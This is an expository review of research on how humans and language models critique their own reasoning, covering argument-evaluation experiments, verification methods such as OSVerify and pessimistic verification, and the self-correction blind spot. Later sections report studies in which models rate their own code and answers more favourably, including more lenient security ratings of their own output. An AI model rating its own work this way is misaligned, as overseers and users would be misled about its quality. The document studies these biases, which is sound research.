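On the fourth problem, the researchers switched the labels so that each participant's real answer and argument appeared as someone else's. Participants who had answered wrongly saw the right answer presented as their own, while those who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong one. The researchers later described the trick and excluded everyone who said they had noticed it.

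A second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage at the start. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change it before the researchers showed them anybody else's.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| People in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
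| Rejected it when it supported a right answer | 41% | 43% |

Writing an argument did little to expose wrong answers. Among the 86 people in the second experiment's main analysis, 20% of those with a wrong intuitive answer to the key problem changed it when they wrote their argument, as did 24% of those with a right one. So seeing a problem twice was not enough to make people good critics of their own answers.

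The number of people with the right answer also rose in the first experiment, from 44 to 68 of the 108, but this is weaker evidence than the rejection rates. The 64 who started with a wrong answer had seen the right answer labelled as their own, so 64 people would have finished with the right answer if everyone had kept the one attributed to them. The rejection rates are also open to another explanation, since people may have rejected an argument for a wrong answer because the right answer, now labelled as theirs, looked better, rather than because they found a flaw in the argument.

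Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. People who noticed the trick were excluded, and they tended to have done well on the problems, so those who remained may just have paid little attention. The exclusion rule covered everyone who said they had noticed, although only 32% of them could identify the altered problem in the first experiment. The remaining participants were therefore probably unaware of the trick, but more careful reasoners might not have behaved the same way. Still, inattention alone would not easily explain why people rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones.

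A broader objection to the theory is that reasoning might have evolved for argument and later acquired other functions, such as reflection and planning. The theory's defenders can reply that it allows for solitary reasoning and predicts that this reasoning will be biased. Another objection is that studies of argument skills often measure different things, because some examine the content of arguments and others their structure. Trouche and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the same argument twice, once as the participant's own and once as someone else's.

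A harder objection to answer is that an experiment on adults today cannot show why an ability evolved. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues note that their results resemble earlier findings of this kind.

How critically people evaluate an argument may depend more on whether they disagree with it than on who made it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluation. If so, a new reviewer who already agrees with a draft may be almost as lenient as its author.

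### Language-model methods based on argumentation theory

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, turned Toulmin's model into eight yes-or-no questions. They include whether the premises have support, whether the logical connections are valid and whether the conclusion follows. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a plan that divides its reasoning into premises and conclusions, without a final answer.
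2. It answers the eight questions about the plan.
3. If at least seven answers are positive, it goes on to step 4. Otherwise, it starts again. After five attempts the threshold drops to five positive answers, and after ten the model uses its latest plan regardless.
4. It follows the plan to write the final answer.

Castagna and colleagues tried this with five models from 2024 on 40 reasoning and mathematics questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. Scores were about 5% higher on average than with a plain prompt or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to think step by step. They also ran two models with the plan alone to find out what the critical questions contributed.

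| Model and task | Plain prompt | Plan only | Plan and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron 51B, mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

Planning alone accounted for 18% to 71% of the improvement. The contribution of the questions is small for a test of this size. For Llama on reasoning, it was 0.10, or two extra points in total across 20 questions. The researchers also intervened in the grading, for example by prompting GPT-4o again when it marked an answer down for being too long.

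The method depends on the model's ability to judge its own plan. A model that misreads 1.00 as the price of the bat could answer yes to all eight questions. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty plans can pass, and every reply they saw the method produce was one the plain model would sometimes give.

Questions about a particular argument might expose more, but models do not produce them reliably. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) describes filtering out model-written questions that introduced new topics, criticised claims the speaker did not hold, or could apply to any argument. All eight questions above would be filtered out for the last reason. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built a dataset of about 5,000 annotated questions and found that the 11 models they tested had difficulty with the task.

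Two entries in a 2025 competition on this task used Walton's schemes directly. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning system, which gives a model the definitions and question templates of the schemes that appear in a text. It then prompts the model to act as a strict, sceptical judge and select the three best questions. Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, had the model set out the parts of the argument by filling in the scheme's template before it wrote any questions. A good score in the competition is evidence that a system produces good questions, but those questions may not lead to better revised answers.

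Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use arguments with graded strengths to decide whether a claim is true. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of those. The model gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula then calculates its final strength. If an argument has base score $v_0$, combined attack $v_a$ and combined support $v_s$, its strength is

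$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s)&\text{if } v_a\ge v_s\\[2pt] v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a)&\text{if } v_s>v_a\end{cases}$$

The system classifies the claim as true if its strength is above 0.5. For example, the four arguments about the puzzle could have base scores of 0.5 for A (the wrong draft), 0.9 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.9 for D. With D present, C falls to 0.08, B falls only to 0.83 and the draft ends at 0.09. Without D, C keeps its 0.8, B falls to 0.18 and the draft reaches 0.41. Removing D made the draft acceptable in Dung's framework, but here the draft cannot pass 0.5, because an argument with attackers but no supporters cannot rise above its base score.

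Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. Their method's overall accuracy was comparable to that of chain-of-thought prompting. With one argument on each side, GPT-4o mini scored 81% on claims about common misconceptions (79% with chain-of-thought prompting), 74% on claims that require strategic reasoning (75%) and 71% on medical claims (72%).

In these runs, the model also set the base score of the claim itself. When the researchers fixed that score at 0.5, so that only the arguments affected the result, accuracy fell to 74%, 66% and 62%. Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from the model's direct rating of the claim.

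The main benefit is that people can correct the result. A user can change an argument's score or add an objection, and the formula guarantees that the claim's strength will not move in the wrong direction. In one example, the open model Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false. Lowering the score of a fallacious argument against the claim from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the verdict, but a person had to recognise the fallacy first.

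## Finding the error in a draft

A critic has to find an error before a reviser can fix it. Self-critique is promising because checking an answer can take far less work than producing one, though not for every question.

### When checking is easier than producing

The satisfiability problem, from computer science, is the standard example. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to choose values that make every clause true. In this small case, $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not":

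$$(a\lor b)\land(\lnot a\lor c)\land(\lnot b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot c)$$

Suppose someone proposes that $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false. We can check this by looking at each of the four clauses once, and all of them are true. If someone instead proposes that all three variables are true, the third clause is false, which is enough to reject the proposal. Finding a solution can take much longer. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but 100 variables allow about $10^{30}$. Search programs can rule out many of these at once, but some formulas still require a very long search, even though checking a proposed solution takes only one look at each clause.

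The advantage depends on what the answer claims. If the answer is that no combination works, there is no combination to test against the clauses. The same difficulty arises when a draft claims to list every solution or to give the largest possible value. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two checks on mathematical answers. A backward check tests the final answer against the conditions in the problem, as when a critic adds up the two prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle. It doesn't use the draft's reasoning, so a mistake there cannot affect it, but it may fail to show that the answer is incomplete. A forward check tests, in order, whether each claim in the reasoning follows. It can locate the faulty step and reveal missing cases, but in a long solution it may miss one of the problem's conditions.

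BiVerify accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks, so a revised answer must pass both again. On 170 competition problems, with seven model settings, it was on average 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the best existing method in the comparison. It also did better than either check alone. But both checks could use software for exact calculation, so the results do not measure how well a model can detect errors unaided.

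Checking also loses much of its advantage when it requires knowledge that the model lacked when it wrote the draft. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty because it learned the wrong year in training, it will probably check the draft against the same wrong year and find no error. It is more likely to catch an arithmetic slip, because it may well do the sum correctly the next time.

### Locating an error and repairing it

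Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of model-written solutions to five kinds of problem: multi-step arithmetic, logical deduction, sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, and completing sequences of brackets. Models of the time were poor at identifying the first wrong step in each solution. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, however, they could go back to that point and improve their accuracy on all five tasks.

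The result suggested that the weak step in self-correction was finding the error. This resembles the finding that children can usually fix a confusing passage once they have identified it. But the error locations came from labels, so the model received oracle feedback about both the existence of an error and its location. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier, a model that only sorts inputs into categories, on mistakes from other kinds of task. It found errors better than a prompted large model did, so finding errors did not require a model that was good at solving the problems.

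Reasoning models have since improved on this. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with several reasoning models and concluded that they were beginning to identify their own errors. In another 2026 experiment, an open model with only four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, located 52% of the mistakes in BIG-Bench Mistake. Researchers have also moved on to much harder material. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers.

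### Hidden error detection

The 52% figure comes from Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They also studied whether a model can correct an error without mentioning it. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They then checked both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer that followed against the known solution.

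One study tested Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the R1 models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases, meaning that they reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer without openly correcting the mistake. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. On harder competition problems, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B more often corrected itself in its written reasoning, in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones. It recovered silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%.

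Silent recovery might only mean that the models had memorised the answers to well-known test problems, or that they ignored the damaged reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with new, unpublished problems. To test the second, they hid the question while the model wrote its answer, and in another test they made the answer begin with a phrase that referred back to the reasoning. Silent recovery still occurred in all these tests.

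Recovery was rare when the models made their own mistakes, though. On the original school problems, between 0.2% and 1.9% of all answers were right despite wrong reasoning. These percentages understate the recovery rate because most of the reasoning was right and needed no recovery. When the reasoning was wrong, the final answer was right in about 5% to 11% of cases, still far below the rates for inserted mistakes. A likely reason is that an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 conflicts with what the model would otherwise compute, while its own errors usually do not. Tests with inserted errors can therefore make a critic look much better than it will be on real drafts.

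Phan and colleagues then looked for the source of the recovery in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. For 1,000 questions, they compared a normal run with a run that had recovered silently from an inserted mistake. If $h_{\text{rec}}(q)$ and $h_{\text{norm}}(q)$ are the average activations in one layer while the model writes its final answer to question $q$, the "critique vector" is the average difference:

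$$v=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{q}\bigl(h_{\text{rec}}(q)-h_{\text{norm}}(q)\bigr)$$

Steering means adding a multiple of this vector, $\alpha v$, to the activations while the model runs. With $\alpha=1$, detection of wrong steps rose by about 5% on a set of mathematical solutions, and Qwen3-4B's score on BIG-Bench Mistake rose from 52% to 56%. In one example, the unsteered 32-billion-parameter model rechecked a calculation and again gave 9 + 20 as 30, but the steered model found the error and gave 29. On school problems with inserted mistakes, steering raised Qwen3-4B's final accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting the vector lowered it to just above 50%.

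These effects show that the vector influences error detection, but it may work partly by making the model more likely to report errors in general. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly", and steering made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to report errors in correct solutions. The benefit on ordinary problems was small. On two mathematics contests with 30 problems each, steering never added more than two correct answers for any of the four models.

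### Combining several reviews

If one review often misses an error, a simple remedy is to run several. Suppose each review has a 40% chance of catching a real error and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound draft. If eight reviews are independent, the chance that at least one catches the error is

$$1-0.6^8\approx 0.98$$

The chance that at least one raises a false alarm about a sound draft is

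$$1-0.95^8\approx 0.34$$

The result depends on how many objections it takes to reject a draft:

| Rule | Flawed drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One review objects | 40% | 5% |
| At least one of eight objects | 98% | 34% |
| At least two of eight object | 89% | 6% |
| At least five of eight object | 17% | Less than 0.01% |

A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single review here, because most reviews miss any given error. Requiring two objections looks like an excellent compromise only because the calculation assumes the reviews are independent.

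Reviews by one model are not independent, because they come from the same weights. They share the same gaps in knowledge and tend to miss errors in the same steps, and random sampling changes only some of which errors are found. In the extreme case, a model always catches the same 40% of errors and never catches the other 60%, so eight reviews would find no more errors than one review would. False alarms can also repeat across reviews, in which case rejecting a draft after any objection would discard fewer correct drafts than the table suggests.

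Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured what additional reviews contribute. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. They set the number of objections needed to reject a solution so that as many flawed solutions as possible were rejected, but no more than 5% of the sound ones. This caught 41.4% of the flawed solutions with 16 reviews per solution and 39.7% with 64. Some flawed solutions drew objections no more often than some sound ones did. If each review had instead had a 40% chance of objecting to any flawed solution and a 5% chance of objecting to any sound one, 64 reviews would have separated them almost perfectly.

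Pessimistic verification accepts the risk of false alarms and rejects a solution if any review finds a flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared three versions:

- The simple version runs several reviews of the whole proof in parallel.
- The vertical version divides the proof into short passages and asks for a close review of each.
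- The progressive version reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as a review finds an error, so it spends little on obviously bad proofs.

When each review covers a different passage, the model is also less likely to overlook the same step repeatedly. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the sound proofs and rejected about 68% of the flawed ones in a single review. With up to seven checks in the progressive version, it accepted 86% of the sound proofs and rejected 84% of the flawed ones. Majority voting made almost no difference in these tests.

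Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined cases where a model had rejected a proof that the human graders had marked as sound:

| Model | Cases | Serious error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger models mostly found faults that the graders had missed, while the weakest mostly reported faults that did not exist. The researchers were judging their own method, but Nie and colleagues found similar problems in another collection of graded solutions. They changed five of its 42 "valid" solutions to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Rejecting a proof after any objection is therefore much safer with a strong model than with a weak one, and imperfect grading can hide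 the difference.

### Proposing errors and judging them

OSVerify, the method that Nie and colleagues developed, tries to keep the sensitivity of pessimistic verification while discarding its false alarms. It gives the search for errors and the judgement of each suspected error to separate agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task. It works as follows:

1. A model divides the solution into two parts and, if they are long enough, divides each part again.
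2. The proposer examines the whole solution and every part, with the full text still available, and lists possible errors. When it examines the whole, it also considers whether the solution answers the question.
3. The judge receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and repeats this judgement 16 times.
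4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a set threshold.

If $P(e)$ is the share of verdicts that call error $e$ serious, the solution's score is the largest such share:

$$s=\max_{e}P(e)$$

The proposer can raise many doubtful objections because the judge examines each one, which builds meta-verification into the review. Judging a particular objection should be easier than searching a whole proof for one, so this step again uses the asymmetry between producing and checking. On research problems, gpt-oss-120b did separate serious errors from other objections better than it separated flawed solutions from sound ones. The probability of ranking a random pair correctly, the measure of resolution used for Ana and Ben, was 0.90 for objections and 0.68 for whole solutions. The comparison is inexact because a stronger model supplied the correct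 labels for the objections, while people labelled the solutions.

The main test used 108 solutions to Putnam problems, 200 solutions from Hard2Verify (which draws on recent mathematics competitions), and 94 solutions to research problems from the First Proof challenge. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when each method could reject no more than 5% of the sound ones. A zero means the method could not stay within this limit.

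| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any of 16 reviews objects | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Best threshold for 16 reviews | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a judge trained by reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

With GPT-5-mini, OSVerify also beat the best threshold on all three sets, though the margin on Hard2Verify was small (85.7% to 82.9%). When each method used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, repeated reviews caught 41.4% of the flawed solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2%, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

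The practical benefit depends on how many drafts are sound. Let $p$ be the share that are sound, $d$ the share of flawed drafts rejected and $f$ the share of sound drafts rejected. An expert who reads everything that passes will read, on average, this many drafts for each sound one:

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p(1-f)}$$

If one draft in ten is sound and $f$ is 5%, the First Proof figures imply that the expert would read about 7 drafts with repeated reviews and 5 with OSVerify. This is a useful saving, but most of those drafts would still be wrong.

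The figures in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure performance. In a fairer test, they set each threshold on 100 other sound solutions and applied it to the Putnam set. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 sound ones. Repeated reviews rejected no solutions, because their threshold for rejection was too strict.

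### Checking research proofs

Nie and colleagues also applied OSVerify, with stronger models, to 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found significant mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after the papers were revised. The count of confirmed mistakes leaves out false alarms, and the developers of a method have an interest in reporting its successes.

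In another case, OSVerify found an error that a dozen ordinary reviews had missed. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves a conjecture in number theory about elliptic curves. ChatGPT-6 Pro produced the initial proof. Chi later ran 12 separate checks of a draft with two models, Codex 6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OSVerify found a false general claim about the coefficients of a power series and suggested a fix for the three places that depended on it. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing else.

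If the 12 checks were independent and each had a 40% chance of catching the error, all of them would miss it only about once in 460 times. Either the chance of catching this error was much lower than 40%, or the checks tended to miss the same errors, even though they used models from two companies. Because OSVerify succeeded with an older model, the way it divided the work probably mattered more than the model's general ability. But this is one error in one paper, and Liu helped to develop OSVerify.

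Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a similar case in which the first repair was not enough. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture, Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews with ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. A repaired draft therefore needs a new check of the whole argument, including parts that passed before.

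*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) requires the model to establish every step of a proof. For each step, the model writes a more detailed derivation and lists which statements come from the proof itself, which come from outside sources and which are trivial. It has to prove or cite every outside result. It may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and it then has to re-examine that fault. If it can neither confirm a step nor find a fault, the step stays open. The method accepts a proof only when every step is confirmed, and it gives up after five attempts in a row without progress.

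This puts the burden of proof on the draft, whereas OSVerify accepts a solution unless it can confirm an objection. Sun tested the method on 21 research proofs, 10 of them flawed. An ordinary review of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 flawed proofs, and the step-by-step method caught all 10. But it failed to verify 3 of the 11 sound proofs, a far higher share than the 5% limit in the OSVerify tests. Both rates are imprecise because the sample was so small.

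Missing knowledge contributed to both kinds of mistake. The ordinary review accepted the two flawed proofs because they presented false mathematics, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. Asking for the source of every outside claim exposed them. The three sound proofs failed review because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, experts would assume that a group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, but the general definition does not guarantee this. The model did not know the convention, so it would not make the assumption and could not complete the step. An open step of this kind is better treated as a question for the author than as evidence that the proof is wrong.

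## Reviewing one's own work and reviewing another's

Dividing up a review helps less if the reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes as the author. The four common choices of reviewer differ in how much they share with the model that wrote the draft.

| Reviewer | Sees the conversation behind the draft | Has the generator's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Yes | Yes |
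| Same model, fresh context | No | Yes |
| Different model | Usually not | No |
| Group of models | Depends on the design | Some or all may |

A fresh context removes the influence of the previous conversation, such as arguments in favour of the draft, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. A different model may have learned that fact, although models trained on similar text can have the same gaps.

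### The self-correction blind spot

When a model leaves an error in its answer, it may be unable to correct the error, or it may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. Tsui either inserts the error into the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model continue, or puts it in the user's turn and has the model reply. When the error was that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected it in the user's turn but ended its own turn without comment.

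The blind spot $B$ compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

$$B=1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

On 286 trivial questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore $1-0.427/0.997$, or about 57%.

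The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's correction rate when errors appear in its own turn instead of the user's, not the share of errors it misses. On a set of harder mathematical solutions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, corrected only 18.1% of the errors when they came from the user and 2.0% when they were in its own turn. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed to correct most of the errors in either position.

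Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. The table gives the average share of right answers.

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

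The models could evidently correct many of these errors. But every test item contained an error, so the gains don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. A developer would also need to know that before adding the word to every draft.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and in some cases did slightly better on errors in their own turn.

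To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%, but its correction rate for the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall accounts for a little of the reduction in the blind spot, because the rate for the user's errors is the denominator of the ratio. Fewer than 2% of the training examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

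The models' activations provide further evidence. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two positions of an error and subtracted a multiple of this average while the model processed an error in its own turn. This raised Llama's success on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely altered the activations along this direction, so it seems to work differently.

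The experiment measures whether a model corrects itself spontaneously, since nobody asks it to review the error in its own turn. When the error is in the user's turn, however, the model has to reply. The two conditions therefore differ both in who seems to have made the error and in whether a new turn has begun. Tsui limits the conclusion to the error's role in the conversation.

The results for natural errors are much less encouraging. Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. With only this change, the models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. This is a lower bound on the share they were able to correct, since a model may be able to correct a user's error and still not do so. Inserted errors are easier to catch, as they also were in the silent-recovery experiments, so 64.5% is not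 an estimate of the share of natural mistakes that a new reviewer would fix.

### Rating code in different parts of a conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models for explicit judgements. They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it. In one experiment, models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software problems from the SWE-bench collection, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then determined whether each patch worked. The researchers chose problems that an older model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common enough to study.

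The measure of success was resolution, as in the example of Ana and Ben: here, the chance that a passing patch outscored a failing one. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches gave these results:

| Where the patch appeared | Resolution |
|---|---|
| In the user's turn of a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In an earlier turn by the model | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

The ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 in the same turn. The bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. This narrowed the gap between them, so a developer cannot fix the problem by subtracting a constant from every score.

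The bias was strongest when a model's own code appeared in its own turn. Position alone was not enough to produce it. Claude Sonnet 4's resolution was still 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them in an earlier turn. A developer can therefore easily miss the bias by testing a critic on other models' code. They may measure 0.99 and then use the critic on code it wrote itself, where the figure is lower.

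Khullar and colleagues had models rate code for security risk rather than correctness. The ratings were much more lenient when the code was part of the model's own earlier output. Telling the model who wrote the code made much less difference. In a new conversation, the researchers told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author, and its average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten.

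A likely reason is that telling the reviewer "you wrote this" adds one fact about the code but leaves the rest of its context unchanged. In the original conversation, the model has already presented the code as its solution, and a favourable rating is consistent with that. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment in human psychology, where people defend a course of action because they started it, but they did not establish what happens inside the model. Familiarity with a text also seemed to matter more than authorship when students proofread their essays, though the causes may differ.

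Multiple-choice questions gave a simpler version of the result. Models rated every option, chose one, and rated all the options again. Their rating of the chosen option rose more than their ratings of the others. The questions included 1,000 with no answer, added to control for what the models knew. Choosing an option gave a model no new evidence about it, so a higher rating afterwards is hard to justify. The effect was smaller and less consistent in open-ended questions.

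Asking for a review in the original conversation takes less computation, because the software can reuse what it has already computed for the earlier text. For GPT-5's code, however, reviews done this way were noticeably worse at distinguishing good patches from bad ones.

### Review in a fresh context

The ratings show how well a model can sort finished work, but a critic also has to find particular faults. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared ways of doing this with one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each of which received five planted errors. There were four kinds of review:

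- One review in the session that produced the work.
- A second review in that session, with the first one still visible.
- A review in a fresh session that received the work and the original request.
- A review in a fresh session that received only the work.

Precision ($P$) is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall ($R$) is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, so a review has to do reasonably well on both to score highly. The table gives averages from the corrected version of the study.

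| Review | Faults reported per item | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, work only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh review of the work alone was clearly better than a second review in the same session ($p=0.004$). It scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the same session, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.26$). Both found about 1.4 of the five planted errors per item. The fresh review reported fewer other faults, but some of those other faults may have been real, because the scoring counted only planted errors as correct.

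In the first version of the study, Song claimed a reliable advantage over every alternative, but later found that it came from the first of three runs. In the second run, a single review in the same session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. Song also excluded the third run of that condition because most of the reported faults appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, and there was no way to confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

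This is a small study by a single author. The reviews in the original session were in Korean, like the work itself, and the fresh ones were in English, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the context. The scoring may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage, because it compared the wording of each reported fault with a Korean description of the planted error. But the model may also reason better in English.

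A reviewer sometimes needs to see the request, for example to check whether a report answers the client's question. The planted errors were mostly visible in the work itself, such as a wrong number or a contradiction. Song's reviewers who saw the request found fewer omissions than those who didn't (13% versus 19%), but no statistical test supports that comparison.

A new session gives the reviewer a different starting point, but the reviewer still has to open the source to check a citation, as the paper's own history shows. In one new session, the reviewer reported 15 errors in a draft, including numbers in the summary that did not match the results. In a later session, the reviewer found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented authors' names, which the first review had missed. The first public version still contained figures attributed to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper.

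### Preference for one's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over another's. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which the same output gets a different rating because of where it appears. In their review of earlier research, Khullar and colleagues describe one explanation for self-preference, which is that models favour text that is highly predictable to them, as their own text usually is. Moving an answer to a fresh context removes the conversation but leaves the answer's wording unchanged.

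A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so the choice alone doesn't show bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared each model's ranking of its own medical answers with a panel of other models' rankings of the same answers. All eight models ranked their own answers more favourably than the panel did. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family by about as much. Telling the models which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would do little to prevent it.

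Even this comparison cannot fully separate liking an answer from sharing its mistakes. If a model wrongly believes a drug is safe, it will probably approve any answer that recommends the drug, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for such errors by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of math problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a clear preference remained in 7 of the 11 models.

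The direction of the bias also varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 were biased against it and 3 had almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own work. In the medical study, every judge was biased in the same direction, so the direction seems to depend on the task, the models and the method of measurement. Developers should measure the bias of the particular judge they plan to use instead of applying a standard correction.

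Some evidence of self-preference also comes from ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. They may have favoured their own style, or been unable to recognise what made the human work better.

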